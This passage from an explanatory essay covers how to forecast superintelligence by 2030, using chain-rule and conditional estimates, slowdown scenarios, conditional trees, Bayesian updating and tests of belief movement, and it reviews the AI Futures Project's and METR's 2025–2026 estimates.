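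The second step concerns how fast AI can learn. People acquire complex skills over 20 to 30 years by trying things one after another, and an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human chef. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that if AI had to learn this way, even a perfect learning algorithm would produce no AI lawyers or chemists until about 2073. In coding and mathematics, companies have since avoided the problem by having models practise on huge numbers of tasks that a computer can mark. The 40% estimate for this step now looks low for that kind of work, but less clearly so for work where feedback takes months.

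The cost step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. A leading chip in 2023 performed about 10¹⁵ for perhaps $2.50 an hour, so matching a brain would take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They expected hardware to become 10 to 100 times as cost-effective by 2043. That would not be enough unless AGI also needed no more than a thousandth of the brain's computation, and they struggled to put the probability of this above 20%.

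AI now does some skilled work for customers who plainly aren't paying $250,000 an hour, so at least part of what a brain does needs far less computation than their estimate for the whole. AI's improvements haven't come from it becoming more expensive, according to the title of an analysis by Anders Cairns Woodruff. That analysis is on the reading list for *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The list also includes Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months, which is relevant to the fifth step. At that pace, capacity grows a thousandfold in under six years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought production would be easy to expand if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Fast growth now makes the middle of that range look more achievable,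 but capacity also rises when chips improve, so it doesn't directly measure how many wafers are made.

Suppose these developments lead someone to raise the four probabilities to illustrative values of 95%, 80%, 70% and 80%, and to leave robots at 60%. The overall estimate rises from 0.4% to 9.6%. It cannot exceed 38% unless the probabilities for the last five steps change, because their product is 38%.

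The probability of ASI could be higher than 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their event is much harder to reach than superhuman AGI that is expensive to run. An ASI in a laboratory would not need robots or mass production, or have to meet the $25 limit. Without those three steps, their figures multiply to about 9% by 2043. That still isn't an estimate for ASI by 2030, because it leaves out the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the earlier deadline would lower the remaining probabilities.

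### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump had to pass six stages, and Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%, according to the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy*. The 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in August, but Silver was more clearly wrong to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have at best an even chance at the fifth.

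The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his explanation. He says people often multiply probabilities that aren't conditional. Even when they try to condition on the earlier steps, they update less than they would if they had seen those steps succeed. They also treat a step as necessary when the event could happen without it. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who divides an event into enough steps can make it look almost impossible. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

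The chain rule is exact, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps and each step is necessary. jefftk, whose own estimate for cryonics Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that he had met both requirements. He added that businesses routinely multiply the fractions of customers who get through each stage of a sale, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. But a business can check its fractions against last month's customer counts, while there is no record of past superintelligence projects to check the steps against. jefftk concedes that the difficulty of imagining earlier successes is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

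An example shows how much depends on that act of imagination. Suppose there are ten steps, each with an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Now suppose that they share a cause, such as whether today's training methods will work for every kind of task. In half of all cases the methods work and each step has a 98% chance. In the other half they don't, and each has a 62% chance. Each step still averages 80%, but the chance that all ten succeed is

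½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ ½ × 0.817 + ½ × 0.008 ≈ 41%.

The chain rule gives the same 41% if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities. The first step has an 80% chance. Its success makes it more likely that the methods work, so the second step then has an 84% chance. If each earlier step succeeds, the third has an 88% chance, the fourth 91% and the tenth 97%. Most people would hesitate to write down 97% for a step they had just called 80% likely, but using 80% for all ten steps lowers the estimate to 11%.

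Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this criticism. They admit that almost any product of ten probabilities will be low, but say that their steps are general enough to allow for different routes and that their numbers are conditional. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI will build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a reply defending the paper adds that such adjustments have a limit, because if the first AGI needs enormous computing power, it can't help build the factories that its own training depends on. Only weaker or more expensive AI could. The reply is right about the order of events, but AI that falls short of AGI already speeds up some research, so success at the early steps could still raise the later probabilities considerably.

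Dependence between steps can also lower the estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think war and strict regulation become more likely as AGI gets closer, so a forecaster who used the ordinary chance of war over twenty years would get an estimate that is too high.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that the opposite mistake comes from listing routes instead of steps. If ten independent routes to ASI each have a 10% chance of working by the deadline, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the ten are versions of one idea that succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%.

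### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

A deliberate slowdown suits the law of total probability better than the chain rule, because ASI could arrive with or without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a deliberate slowdown is 30%. The chance of ASI by the deadline is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one. Then

P(ASI) = 0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 10% = 35% + 3% = 38%.

This forecaster could truthfully publish either "50%, assuming no slowdown" or "38%", but a reader who missed the condition would take 50% as the overall estimate, which is 12 points too high. Two people can also agree completely about the technology but give very different overall estimates because they disagree about how likely a slowdown is. If both estimate 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, someone who thinks a slowdown has a 10% chance gets 46% overall, and someone who gives it a 60% chance gets 26%.

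The November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" and so correspond to the 50% in the example. In the same post, they urged the industry to pause and governments to negotiate an international agreement. If companies took that advice, the condition would be false, and later events could not show whether the forecasts were right.

Putting a forecast of this kind into the formula can give the wrong answer, because people are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing fast. Suppose fast and slow technical progress are equally likely, and the chance of a slowdown is 50% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%. If slowdowns were impossible, ASI would arrive by the deadline in 80% of the fast futures and 20% of the slow ones. The average is 50%, which is the figure a computer model that leaves out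 slowdowns gives.

But the futures in which nobody slows AI down are mostly ones where progress was slow anyway. Fast progress without a slowdown has a 25% chance (half of 50%), and slow progress without one has a 45% chance (half of 90%). Among those futures, the probability of ASI is

(0.25 × 80% + 0.45 × 20%) / 0.70 ≈ 41%.

The law of total probability requires this 41%, which makes the overall probability 32% instead of 38%. A forecaster who says "assuming no slowdown" should therefore explain whether they mean the futures in which no slowdown happens or a world in which a slowdown could not happen.

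### How likely is a slowdown?

Treating a deliberate slowdown as a remote possibility is harder to justify now than it was before 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another.

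Anthropic has postponed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of development, by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company is moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* also mentions recent delays at OpenAI.

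On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to give the government power to halt the development of dangerous models. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times wrote that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely.

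The opposing evidence is that none of this is binding. Ya Libnan noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary agreement signed at the White House. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt by large companies to burden small ones with rules they can't afford. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, acknowledges that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet.

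These events are better evidence for short delays than for a long halt, and a short delay lowers the probability much less. Suppose the hazard is constant and gives a 50% chance of ASI over four years. Losing six weeks lowers that to 49%, and a delay at one company may not hold back its rivals. If ASI is five generations of models away and each of Amodei's waiting periods adds its full length to the schedule, the total delay is 10 to 15 months, and the probability falls to between 38% and 42%. Only a halt lasting years would lower it to about the 10% in the earlier example.

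A forecaster can allow for this by using more scenarios. For example, they might assign a 60% chance to no slowdown, 25% to compulsory waiting periods and 15% to a long halt, with ASI probabilities of 50%, 40% and 5% respectively. The total probability of ASI is then about 41%, which is higher than the original 38% even though the chance of some kind of slowdown has risen from 30% to 40%. A single figure for "slowdown" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says how long the slowdown would last and who it would apply to.

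### Conditional questions and conditional trees

Forecasting sites can collect conditional probabilities directly. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (Metaculus, 2023) announced questions that ask for the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. The forum post *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* gives the example of a decline at Alphabet, Google's parent company, if Microsoft's Bing does or doesn't reach 5% of the search market. A pair for ASI might ask for the probability that it arrives by the end of 2030 if Congress makes waiting periods compulsory by the end of 2027, and if it doesn't.

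Only one of the two conditions will come true, so only one of the answers can be checked against what happens. The difference between the answers also doesn't measure the law's effect. Congress might pass the law because ASI looked close, so forecasters could give ASI a higher probability with the law than without it.

Conditional questions can also show why people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. If two people give the same probabilities for ASI with and without a slowdown, any difference in their overall estimates comes from how likely they think a slowdown is, so they can discuss politics instead of technology.

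It is difficult to know which conditions to ask about. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find them. Their study concerned human extinction caused by AI before 2100, not the arrival of ASI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of that risk. A conditional tree is a diagram of the answers that branches on whether each event happens. Each branch ends in a revised probability of extinction.

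The team turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team used their answers to choose a shorter list for more careful study. For each question on that list, forecasters estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The team asked them to revise impossible combinations. For ASI, someone who gives a 50% chance that AI research is automated by 2028, and a 60% chance of ASI by 2030 if it is, can't give ASI by 2030 less than 30% overall.

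McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty its answer would remove on average. They measured uncertainty about an event with probability *p* by its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. In the slowdown example, the probability of ASI is 38% and its entropy is 0.958. If the forecaster learned whether there would be a slowdown, the probability would become 50% (entropy 1) or 10% (entropy 0.469). The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.469 = 0.841. The answer would therefore remove 0.117 of the original 0.958, for a score of about 12%.

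A dramatic event gets a low score if it is unlikely. Suppose a breakthrough would raise the same forecaster's probability from 38% to 95% but has only a 1% chance of happening. It scores about 1%, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn that it didn't happen, which would barely change their estimate.

The superforecasters' highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was about AI causing large-scale deaths and the authorities responding ineffectually. The best question with a 2030 deadline, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems in some country would shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. None of the popular AI questions taken from forecasting sites for comparison scored more than 0.3%. Among the questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates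 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could easily have been chance.

For experts who were worried about AI, the best question was instead whether, by 2070, no AGI would have passed a set of tests for alignment, meaning that it behaves as people intend. It scored almost 15%. Their questions for 2030 scored 0.6% on average, compared with 5.9% for later dates, so they expected to learn little about extinction this decade.

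Most questions got only four to eight answers, so one person's strong opinion could put a question at the top of the rankings. The rankings also wouldn't apply to a forecast of when ASI will arrive. Someone who thinks that capable AI will be safe may learn little about the risk of extinction from questions about AI's abilities, but those questions could be the most informative ones for forecasting ASI. Such a forecast would need its own indicators, and they would have to be settled well before 2030 to be useful.

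The scores also depend on how much forecasters expect to change their minds. The institute has put four of the best questions on Metaculus, each paired with the question about extinction. When the first questions resolve in 2030, the researchers hope to check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted.

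## How evidence should change a probability

Someone who has settled on a probability of ASI by 2030 still has to decide how far to move it when a company publishes a test result, a journalist reports a breakthrough, or a year ends without ASI. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if ASI will arrive by the deadline, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it won't. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

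This section uses one invented example. A forecaster starts with a 20% probability of ASI by the deadline, or odds of 0.25. They then see for themselves that AI research has sped up sharply. They think such a speed-up had a 30% chance of happening if ASI will arrive by the deadline and a 5% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.30/0.05 = 6. Multiplying the starting odds by 6 gives new odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

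The estimate tripled even though the speed-up was unlikely with or without ASI, because the size of the update depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities. People easily neglect the 5% chance of a speed-up without ASI, since they more naturally ask how well the evidence fits the claim than how well it fits the alternative. If that chance were 15%, the ratio would be 2 and the new probability 33%. Economists who attribute most of the recent acceleration to higher spending would choose 15%, because companies could spend heavily even if ASI were decades away.

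### When the evidence is a report

Few people can observe a speed-up inside an AI company directly. Most rely on reports, which can be wrong. In the example, a report of a speed-up appears with probability 0.8 if the speed-up is real and 0.1 if it is not.

If ASI will arrive by the deadline, a report can come from a real speed-up or from a mistake, so its probability is

0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.31.

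If ASI won't arrive, the probability is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135.

| What the forecaster learns | Probability if ASI arrives in time | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a speed-up | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| There is a report of one | 31% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 36% |
| There is no report | 69% | 86.5% | 0.80 | 17% |
| There is no speed-up | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 16% |

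The forecaster gave the speed-up a 10% chance before seeing the report. The report is eight times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not, so that chance rises to about 47%. Even with evidence this strong, a speed-up remains slightly less likely than not because its starting probability was so low.

When an event is rare, as the speed-up is here, mistaken reports weaken the evidence much more than missed events do. If every real speed-up led to a report, instead of 80% of them, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 2.3 to 2.6. Cutting the rate of mistaken reports from 10% to 1% would raise it from 2.3 to 5, and the estimate after a report would be 56%.

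### Why the expected change is zero

The forecaster can work out these answers before knowing whether a report will appear. There is a 17% chance of a report, which would raise the estimate to 36.5%, and an 83% chance of no report, which would lower it to 16.6%. The average is

0.17 × 36.5% + 0.83 × 16.6% = 20%,

exactly where the forecaster started. This is true of any evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It means that if seeing something would raise an estimate, not seeing it has to lower the estimate at least slightly. The essay's example of breaking the rule comes from the witch trials, where accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, said that the devil had held her there. Someone who reads fast AI progress as a sign that ASI is near, and slow progress as a sign that companies are hiding their best models,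 is making the same mistake. Writing down both likelihoods before the result is known makes this harder to do.

Forecasters who expect, on average, to raise their probability later should raise it now. If a forecaster who gives a probability of 20% expects next year's models to raise it to 40% on average, their current evidence already supports 40%. The AI Futures Project planned to revise its forecasts quarterly, and it shouldn't be able to predict that the next revision will, on average, move its dates earlier.

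Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies this to people who become more worried about an AI catastrophe each time a company releases a better model, even though they could have predicted that the models would improve. Carlsmith thinks this often happens because an abstract belief doesn't feel real to them until they see the model themselves.

The rule applies to the average change, so the most likely change need not be zero. To adapt one of Carlsmith's examples, suppose there is an 80% chance that AI automates coding by 2028. The forecaster would put the probability of ASI by the deadline at 50% if that happens and 10% if it doesn't. Today's estimate should be the weighted average, 42%. It will probably rise by 8 points, but the 20% chance of a 32-point fall makes the expected change zero.

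Consistency also limits how likely a forecaster can think a large rise is. If a forecaster at probability *p* has a chance *q* of later reaching *k* times *p*, then *q* × *k* × *p* can't be more than *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*k*. As Carlsmith puts it, nobody should give more than a 50% chance that their probability will double, or more than 10% that it will rise tenfold. Someone who gives ASI by 2030 a 5% chance should therefore be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 50%. Many people with low estimates would probably hesitate to say that, in which case 5% is too low for what they believe.

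Forecasters shouldn't stay close to an old estimate just to be consistent. Someone who realises that they ignored last year's evidence should correct their estimate at once, even if the correction is large and other people could have predicted it.

### How much an estimate should move

An estimate can also change too often without drifting in either direction. Someone might go from 20% to 30% after each striking demonstration and back to 20% when the excitement fades. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated how unlikely this should be. By the limit above, a rise from 20% to 30% has at most a two-thirds chance. A fall from 30% to 20% raises the probability of no ASI from 70% to 80%, so it has at most a seven-eighths chance. Ten round trips have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%.

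Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a general test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero when the answer is certain. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

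E[sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)].

Here p₀ is the starting estimate and p_T is the final one. The equation holds for any kind of evidence, so an outsider can apply it without knowing what evidence a forecaster read or how good that evidence was.

In the running example, the estimate rises by 16.5 percentage points if there is a report and falls by 3.4 if there isn't. The average squared change, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.0056. Uncertainty starts at 0.16, rises to 0.232 after a report because the estimate moves closer to 50%, and falls to 0.139 without one. Its weighted average is 0.1544, so uncertainty falls on average by 0.0056, the same amount as the average squared change.

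Once everyone knows whether ASI arrived by 2030, no uncertainty is left, so a forecaster who starts at 20% should expect the squared changes in their probability to total 0.16. One swing between 20% and 50% adds 0.09. Four such swings add 0.36, more than twice the expected total.

However, one person's record on one question can rarely prove anything. Under one of the limits that Augenblick and Rabin derive, a rational forecaster who starts at 20% could have total movement of up to about 2.2, or around 24 swings of 30 points, before an observer could reject the hypothesis that they are rational with 95% confidence. It is even harder to show from one question that a forecaster moved too little, because the evidence may have come in tiny steps.

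The test is much more useful on many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers' forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The same people tended to move too much over time. Among those who forecast most often, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, and less once the researchers removed very small trades.

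Random noise also counts as movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which uses the test on AI agents, notes that if each stated probability contains random error with variance σ², every revision adds 2σ² to expected movement. With a typical error of five percentage points, that is 0.005, almost as much as the report adds in the example. A forecaster who gives 20% one month and 25% the next for no reason will therefore appear to be responding to news. Augenblick and Rabin considered whether noise could explain their volunteers' movement, but the errors would have had to be implausibly large, about 13 points for someone near 50%.

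The test really measures whether estimates tend to drift towards 50%. For a single revision from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(2p − 1)(p − p′).

When the starting estimate is 20%, the expression is positive whenever the next estimate is higher. People whose estimates for ASI keep rising from 20% would fail the test if they did the same on enough questions, even if they never reversed direction. When the starting estimate is 50%, the expression is always zero, so the test cannot detect a mistake in that revision.

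### When time passes without ASI

A year without ASI is evidence too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that ASI arrives in 2027, 30% that it arrives in 2028–2030, and 50% that it comes later or never. Their probability for the end of 2030 is 50%. If 2027 ends without ASI, the 20% is gone and the remaining 80% has to be scaled up to 100%. The new probability is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 37.5%.

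Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If ASI will arrive by the end of 2030, there is a 60% chance that 2027 passes without it (0.30/0.50). If it won't, the chance is 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6, which lowers the odds from 1 to 0.6.

The expected change is still zero, because 0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 37.5% = 50%. But the forecaster can predict in January that the estimate will fall by about a percentage point in most months of 2027. A good forecast declines steadily when an event could happen at any time and hasn't yet. Augenblick and Rabin have a similar example in which a politician will lose an election if he makes a single gaffe, so each day without one improves his chances slightly.

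A forecaster who keeps the estimate at 50% throughout a quiet 2027 is therefore effectively revising it upward, and would need other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 to cancel the 0.6. This is easy to overlook when someone reports that their probability for 2030 "hasn't changed" in a year.

The calculation assumes that nothing else happened in 2027, but forecasters would also learn how fast AI improved that year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) counts the absence of a very large jump in 2025 as evidence. If 2027 also brought slower progress than expected, the estimate should fall below 37.5%, because superintelligence would also look less likely in the years just after 2027. Strong progress could instead raise the estimate above its level at the start of 2027.

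### Counting the same evidence twice

An easy way to misuse Bayes' rule is to treat several reports of one fact as independent. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and reads three news articles about a speed-up, each given a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Multiplying the ratios gives about 12, which would raise the probability to 75%. If all three articles repeat one original report, they provide no more evidence than that report, and the probability should rise only to 36%.

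Even three investigations couldn't justify an estimate of 75%. Suppose three teams independently check whether the speed-up is real, with the same error rates as before, and all report that it is. The speed-up is then almost certain, and the estimate rises to 59%. More investigations couldn't raise it above 60%, the estimate for someone who has seen the speed-up directly, because they only test whether the speed-up is real, and even a real speed-up is limited evidence about ASI.

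In November 2026, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before appeared in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, on Mowshowitz's blog and in the press. Someone who revised their probability a little after reading each of them counted one uncertain estimate three times. The forecasters' analysis may have added something new, but repeating the estimate did not make it more reliable.

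### Expected news and news that fits both views

News that a forecaster already expected should barely change their estimate. If they gave an event a probability of P(E), their new estimate can't be higher than the old one divided by P(E), even if the event was certain to happen in every future with ASI. If they start at 20%, an event they were 95% sure of can raise that estimate to about 21% at most. A new model that follows a trend they were already extrapolating should therefore change their estimate very little. It should matter more to someone who had thought the trend was about to end.

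If the event fails to happen, the change can be much larger. Suppose the 95% came from a 99% chance of the event if ASI arrives by 2030 and a 94% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for a failure is then 0.01/0.06, or about one-sixth, and the probability of ASI falls from 20% to 4%.

People also tend to count evidence as support for their own view without checking whether it fits the opposite view equally well. A record score on a coding test might have a 90% chance if ASI will arrive by 2030 and an 80% chance if it won't. The ratio is 1.125, which would raise a 20% probability of ASI by 2030 to 22%. Someone who expects ASI soon can see the record as confirmation, and so can a sceptic who expected test scores to improve without general intelligence, so the record can't settle their argument. Statements by AI executives that superintelligence is close have the same weakness, because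 an executive who is raising money has reason to make them whether or not they are true.

### Too much weight on weak evidence

In earlier laboratory experiments, people usually reacted too little to evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, pointed out that almost all of those experiments used fairly strong evidence. They showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People reacted too little to strong signals and too much to weak ones, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were. The switch came at signals that were right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

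The curve fitted to the answers gives a rough idea of the effect on the running example, although the participants started from 50% and were not thinking about AI. On that curve, people would treat a likelihood ratio of 6 as about 4, so seeing the speed-up directly would take the forecaster to 50% instead of 60%. They would treat a ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16, and such small overreactions add up. Ten independent pieces of news with a ratio of 1.1 should take the forecaster from 20% to 39%, but a person who overreacted to each of them would end up at 52%.

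Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 index. Option prices moved too much when expiry was months away and daily news was nearly irrelevant, and too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks before expiry. The 2030 deadline is still years away, and most weekly AI news is weak evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive by then. If forecasters behave like these traders, most are overreacting to the weekly news and will underreact if decisive evidence comes.

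Another way to overreact is to give the previous estimate too little weight. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who do this, so that their beliefs mostly reflect the latest signals and never settle. They can even become less confident after seeing evidence in favour. Suppose someone at 90%, or odds of 9, gives that belief only 80% of its proper weight, which means raising the odds to the power 0.8. Favourable evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 then produces odds of 9^0.8 × 1.2 ≈ 7, and their confidence falls to 87%.

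Small lapses of this kind build up. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin with 20 rounds of evidence, beliefs moved 16% too much when each new signal got 15% too much weight, and 66% too much when the previous belief got 15% too little. ASI forecasters can guard against this by starting each revision from their last written estimate rather than asking afresh how close superintelligence feels after the latest release.

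### From 15% to 95%

In December 2024, the writer of an online essay put the probability of ASI by 2030 at about 15%. Somebody replied that OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model had moved them to 95%. It is tempting to read this as a leap from 15% to 95%, which would need a likelihood ratio of

(0.95/0.05) / (0.15/0.85) ≈ 108.

But the two figures came from different people. The essay is dated 12 December, and Simon Willison's *Live blog* (2024) dates the announcement to 20 December, so the 15% did not take o3 into account. The person who replied never gave their own earlier estimate, so we can't work out how strong they must have thought the evidence was.

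| Estimate before o3 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 95% | Highest possible chance of the announcement if ASI won't arrive by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 108 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 19 | 5% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 21% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 47% |

The last column follows from the ratio, because the announcement can't have had more than a 100% chance even if ASI is coming. Someone who went from 15% to 95% because of o3 must have thought that, without ASI by 2030, OpenAI had less than a 1% chance of announcing such a model. That is very hard to defend, because a person who expected ASI in 2035 or 2040 would also have expected some impressive models in the 2020s. If the announcement had a 60% chance with ASI by 2030 and a 20% chance without it, the ratio is 3, and 15% becomes 35%.

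Someone who was already at 90% would have needed a ratio of only 2.1, which is plausible. It is also possible that o3 led the person to accept an argument they had known for years but never taken seriously. In that case, o3 only prompted the change, most of which was an overdue correction.

A forecaster can legitimately move from 15% to 95%, but this normally takes a lot of evidence. Seven independent findings, each twice as probable with ASI by 2030 as without it, would be enough. The person who replied attributed most of the remaining 5% to regulation, which left less than 2.5% for all other obstacles combined. Those include war, a shortage of chips, and the chance that the methods behind o3 would not work for tasks that a computer can't grade.

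## How forecasters changed their estimates in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project dates its forecasts and explains its revisions. Between April 2025 and November 2026, it moved its forecast dates later once and earlier three times. It also changed the milestone it was forecasting, from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder and then, in November 2026, mainly to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The dates therefore don't form a single series, and none of them is a date for ASI.

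### April 2025 to August 2026

In April 2025, the median forecasts behind *AI 2027* were already somewhat later than 2027. The forecasters moved them later still towards the end of the year, mostly because they had corrected problems in their own model. Someone who had spotted those problems in April could have made most of that change then.

| Forecast issued | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
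| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 | Median January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The milestone in the last row is harder to reach than the others, because an SAR must also qualify as an Automated Coder. Lifland's change in November was therefore larger than the difference between the dates.

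Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April 2026 change mostly to METR's time horizons. METR had improved its measurements, and newly tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he required of an Automated Coder because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

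A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Suppose the horizon starts at 4 hours and grows exponentially. With his old inputs it needs 10.6 doublings of 5.5 months each, or 58 months, to reach three working years. With the new ones it needs 9 doublings of 4 months, or 36 months, to reach one. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of the 22 months saved, depending on which input one changes first. So perhaps a third of the shift came from his impression of one model rather than from a measurement. (His published median moved a little less, by about a year and a half.)

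The April update also mentions AI company researchers who expected automated research sooner than the forecasters did. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave this little weight, but pointed out that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. Since some researchers do expect one by then, their view must count as slight evidence for it.

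In August the group added its uplift and revenue methods, and the dates moved only a little. Lifland and colleagues also made it explicit that their forecasts assumed development as fast as is technically feasible. These were their percentiles for an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
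| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters thought an Automated Coder could arrive very soon, but they disagreed about how long it might take if something went wrong. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, while their 90th percentiles are forty years apart.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

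The most important evidence behind the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that over eleven weeks, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free.

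METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz quotes this conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is METR's judgement rather than a statistical calculation, though Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. The report also gives a separate, narrower range for benchmark scores alone.

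| Quantity | Estimate | Range | What the range reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks | About 2x | 1.3x to 3x | METR's overall judgement |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9x | 1.5x to 2.8x | 95% confidence interval |
| The same growth, analysed in other ways | – | 1.1x to 2.9x | Choices made in the analysis |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4x | – | – |

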